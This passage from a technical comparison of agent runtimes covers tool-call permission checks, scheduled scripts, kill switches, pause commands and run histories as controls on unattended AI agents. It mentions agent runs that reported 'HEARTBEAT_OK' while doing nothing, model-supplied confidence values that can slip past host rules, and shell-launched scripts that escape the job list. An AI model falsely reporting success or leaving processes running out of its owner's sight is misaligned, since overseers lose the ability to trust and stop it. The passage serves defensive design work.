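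### Agentao: fixing a run's powers in advance

Hive's host decides when an agent runs. Agentao's host decides what a run may do, and the two designs would combine well.

Agentao checks each tool call before carrying it out, and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. It first refuses a fixed set of dangerous actions, then applies restrictions set for the particular run, then the host's general rules, and finally the defaults of the current mode. Because the run's restrictions come before the general rules, a host can allow shell commands in daytime sessions and refuse them in the nightly digest. Tools from outside servers go through the same checks as local ones. A host could therefore deny an unattended run the scheduling tool, the shell and the calendar in one place, whereas a ban inside the scheduler would cover only the scheduling tool.

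The nightly digest has an equally strict rule for success. It must end with a line that gives the file's name and the number of items. A small program reads that line and reports the result to the scheduler, which can retry a failed run or alert somebody. This would have exposed the OpenClaw runs that answered `HEARTBEAT_OK` and did nothing. The model writes the line itself and could be wrong, so the program should also check that the file exists.

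Host rules can depend on the model in less obvious ways. In another of Agentao's examples, the host lets the agent reply to a customer when the call's confidence value is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value. A more reliable rule would use facts the host can observe, such as the recipient or the number of messages already sent that day.

Agentao also relies on accurate descriptions of tools. If an outside tool labelled "update project settings" can create a nightly job on another company's server, the host may allow it without knowing that its effects last. *Agentao* acknowledges that a runtime can't work out every consequence of an outside tool, and it reports no measurements of how well its checks work or how much they reduce usefulness.

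### Putting scripts on the job list

Banning background scripts would rule out scripts that wait without calling a model, which were among the cheapest ways to monitor something in the benchmarks. Hermes instead lets the scheduler run background scripts.

According to Nous Research, a user can ask Hermes to check memory use every five minutes and send a message whenever it exceeds 85 percent. The agent writes a script and stores it as a job that never calls a model. The user gets no message if the script prints nothing, and an error alert if it crashes or exceeds its time limit (an hour by default). The script runs without the model provider's passwords and keys.

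Such a job gives the agent a check that uses few resources. It goes into Hermes's single job table, where the user can edit, pause or delete it, and a repeat count can end it even if everyone forgets it. The scheduler looks for due jobs only once a minute, so this doesn't suit anything that needs a reaction within seconds.

The list still misses any script that the agent starts directly from the shell. An instruction to use the scheduler for anything that outlasts the conversation would help, and the agent has little reason to ignore the instruction when the scheduler is as convenient as the shell.

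### What an off switch leaves running

A single list lets the owner deal with one job at a time. When something goes wrong and the owner doesn't know which job caused it, a switch that stops them all is quicker.

| Switch | What it stops | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code: `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` | Session jobs, including those already scheduled, and the `/loop` command | Cloud and desktop tasks, background commands |
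| Claude Code: `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` | The agent's option to run commands and helper agents in the background | Monitor scripts, background sessions |
| Hermes: `hermes pause` | New scheduled runs | Runs in progress, runs that a person starts by hand |
| Hermes: `hermes cron cancel` | One run in progress | The job's later runs |

The two Claude Code switches are environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. Anthropic has a third switch for background sessions. Separate switches let a company ban loops while keeping background test runs, but somebody in a hurry has to know which one applies. None of the three covers tasks on Anthropic's servers.

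The Hermes pause covers more. According to Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference*, it also holds back work from Hermes's shared task board and new replies through connected chat apps. It blocks runs requested by an outside scheduling service and asks that service to retry later. The pause doesn't stop runs already in progress, which protects a half-finished backup but also lets a runaway run continue, so the owner may need the cancel command as well.

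Hermes cancels a script job by ending the script and the background processes it started, and an agent job by interrupting the model at the next checkpoint. Cancelling doesn't undo what the run has already done. Deleting a job also cancels its current run.

If nobody lifts a pause, every job misses its runs, and an owner who pauses Hermes at midnight may well have forgotten about it by morning. The command accepts a reason, which helps whoever finds the pause later. A reminder would help more, but it would have to come from outside the paused scheduler.

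The owner can stop everything, including scripts, only from the host, by shutting down the container or withdrawing the agent's credentials. Separate credentials for scheduled runs would let the owner cut off those runs and keep the agent available for ordinary conversation.

### Run histories

After an incident, the owner has to find out what ran. Hermes records every attempt to run a job and marks it as completed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" means the run stopped without reporting a result, for example because the machine restarted. Hermes doesn't repeat such a run automatically, since it may already have sent its message. The history also records missed firings, so an owner can tell a server check that found nothing from one that didn't run.

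The Hermes command `hermes cron doctor` checks all active jobs at once and reports failed runs, undelivered results and overdue jobs without changing anything. Another program can run the command and raise an alarm if it finds a problem. A late start counts as a problem until the job next runs on time, so if a laptop sleeps through the morning, its daily job can cause a day of warnings even after the late run succeeds.

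Agentao records the permission decision, start and end of each tool call, including shell commands. This record could show which call started a forgotten script, which a scheduler's history can't. But a command that launches a background script typically returns at once, so the record would probably show the command as completed while the script was still running. To find out whether the script is still running, the owner has to check the machine's list of processes.
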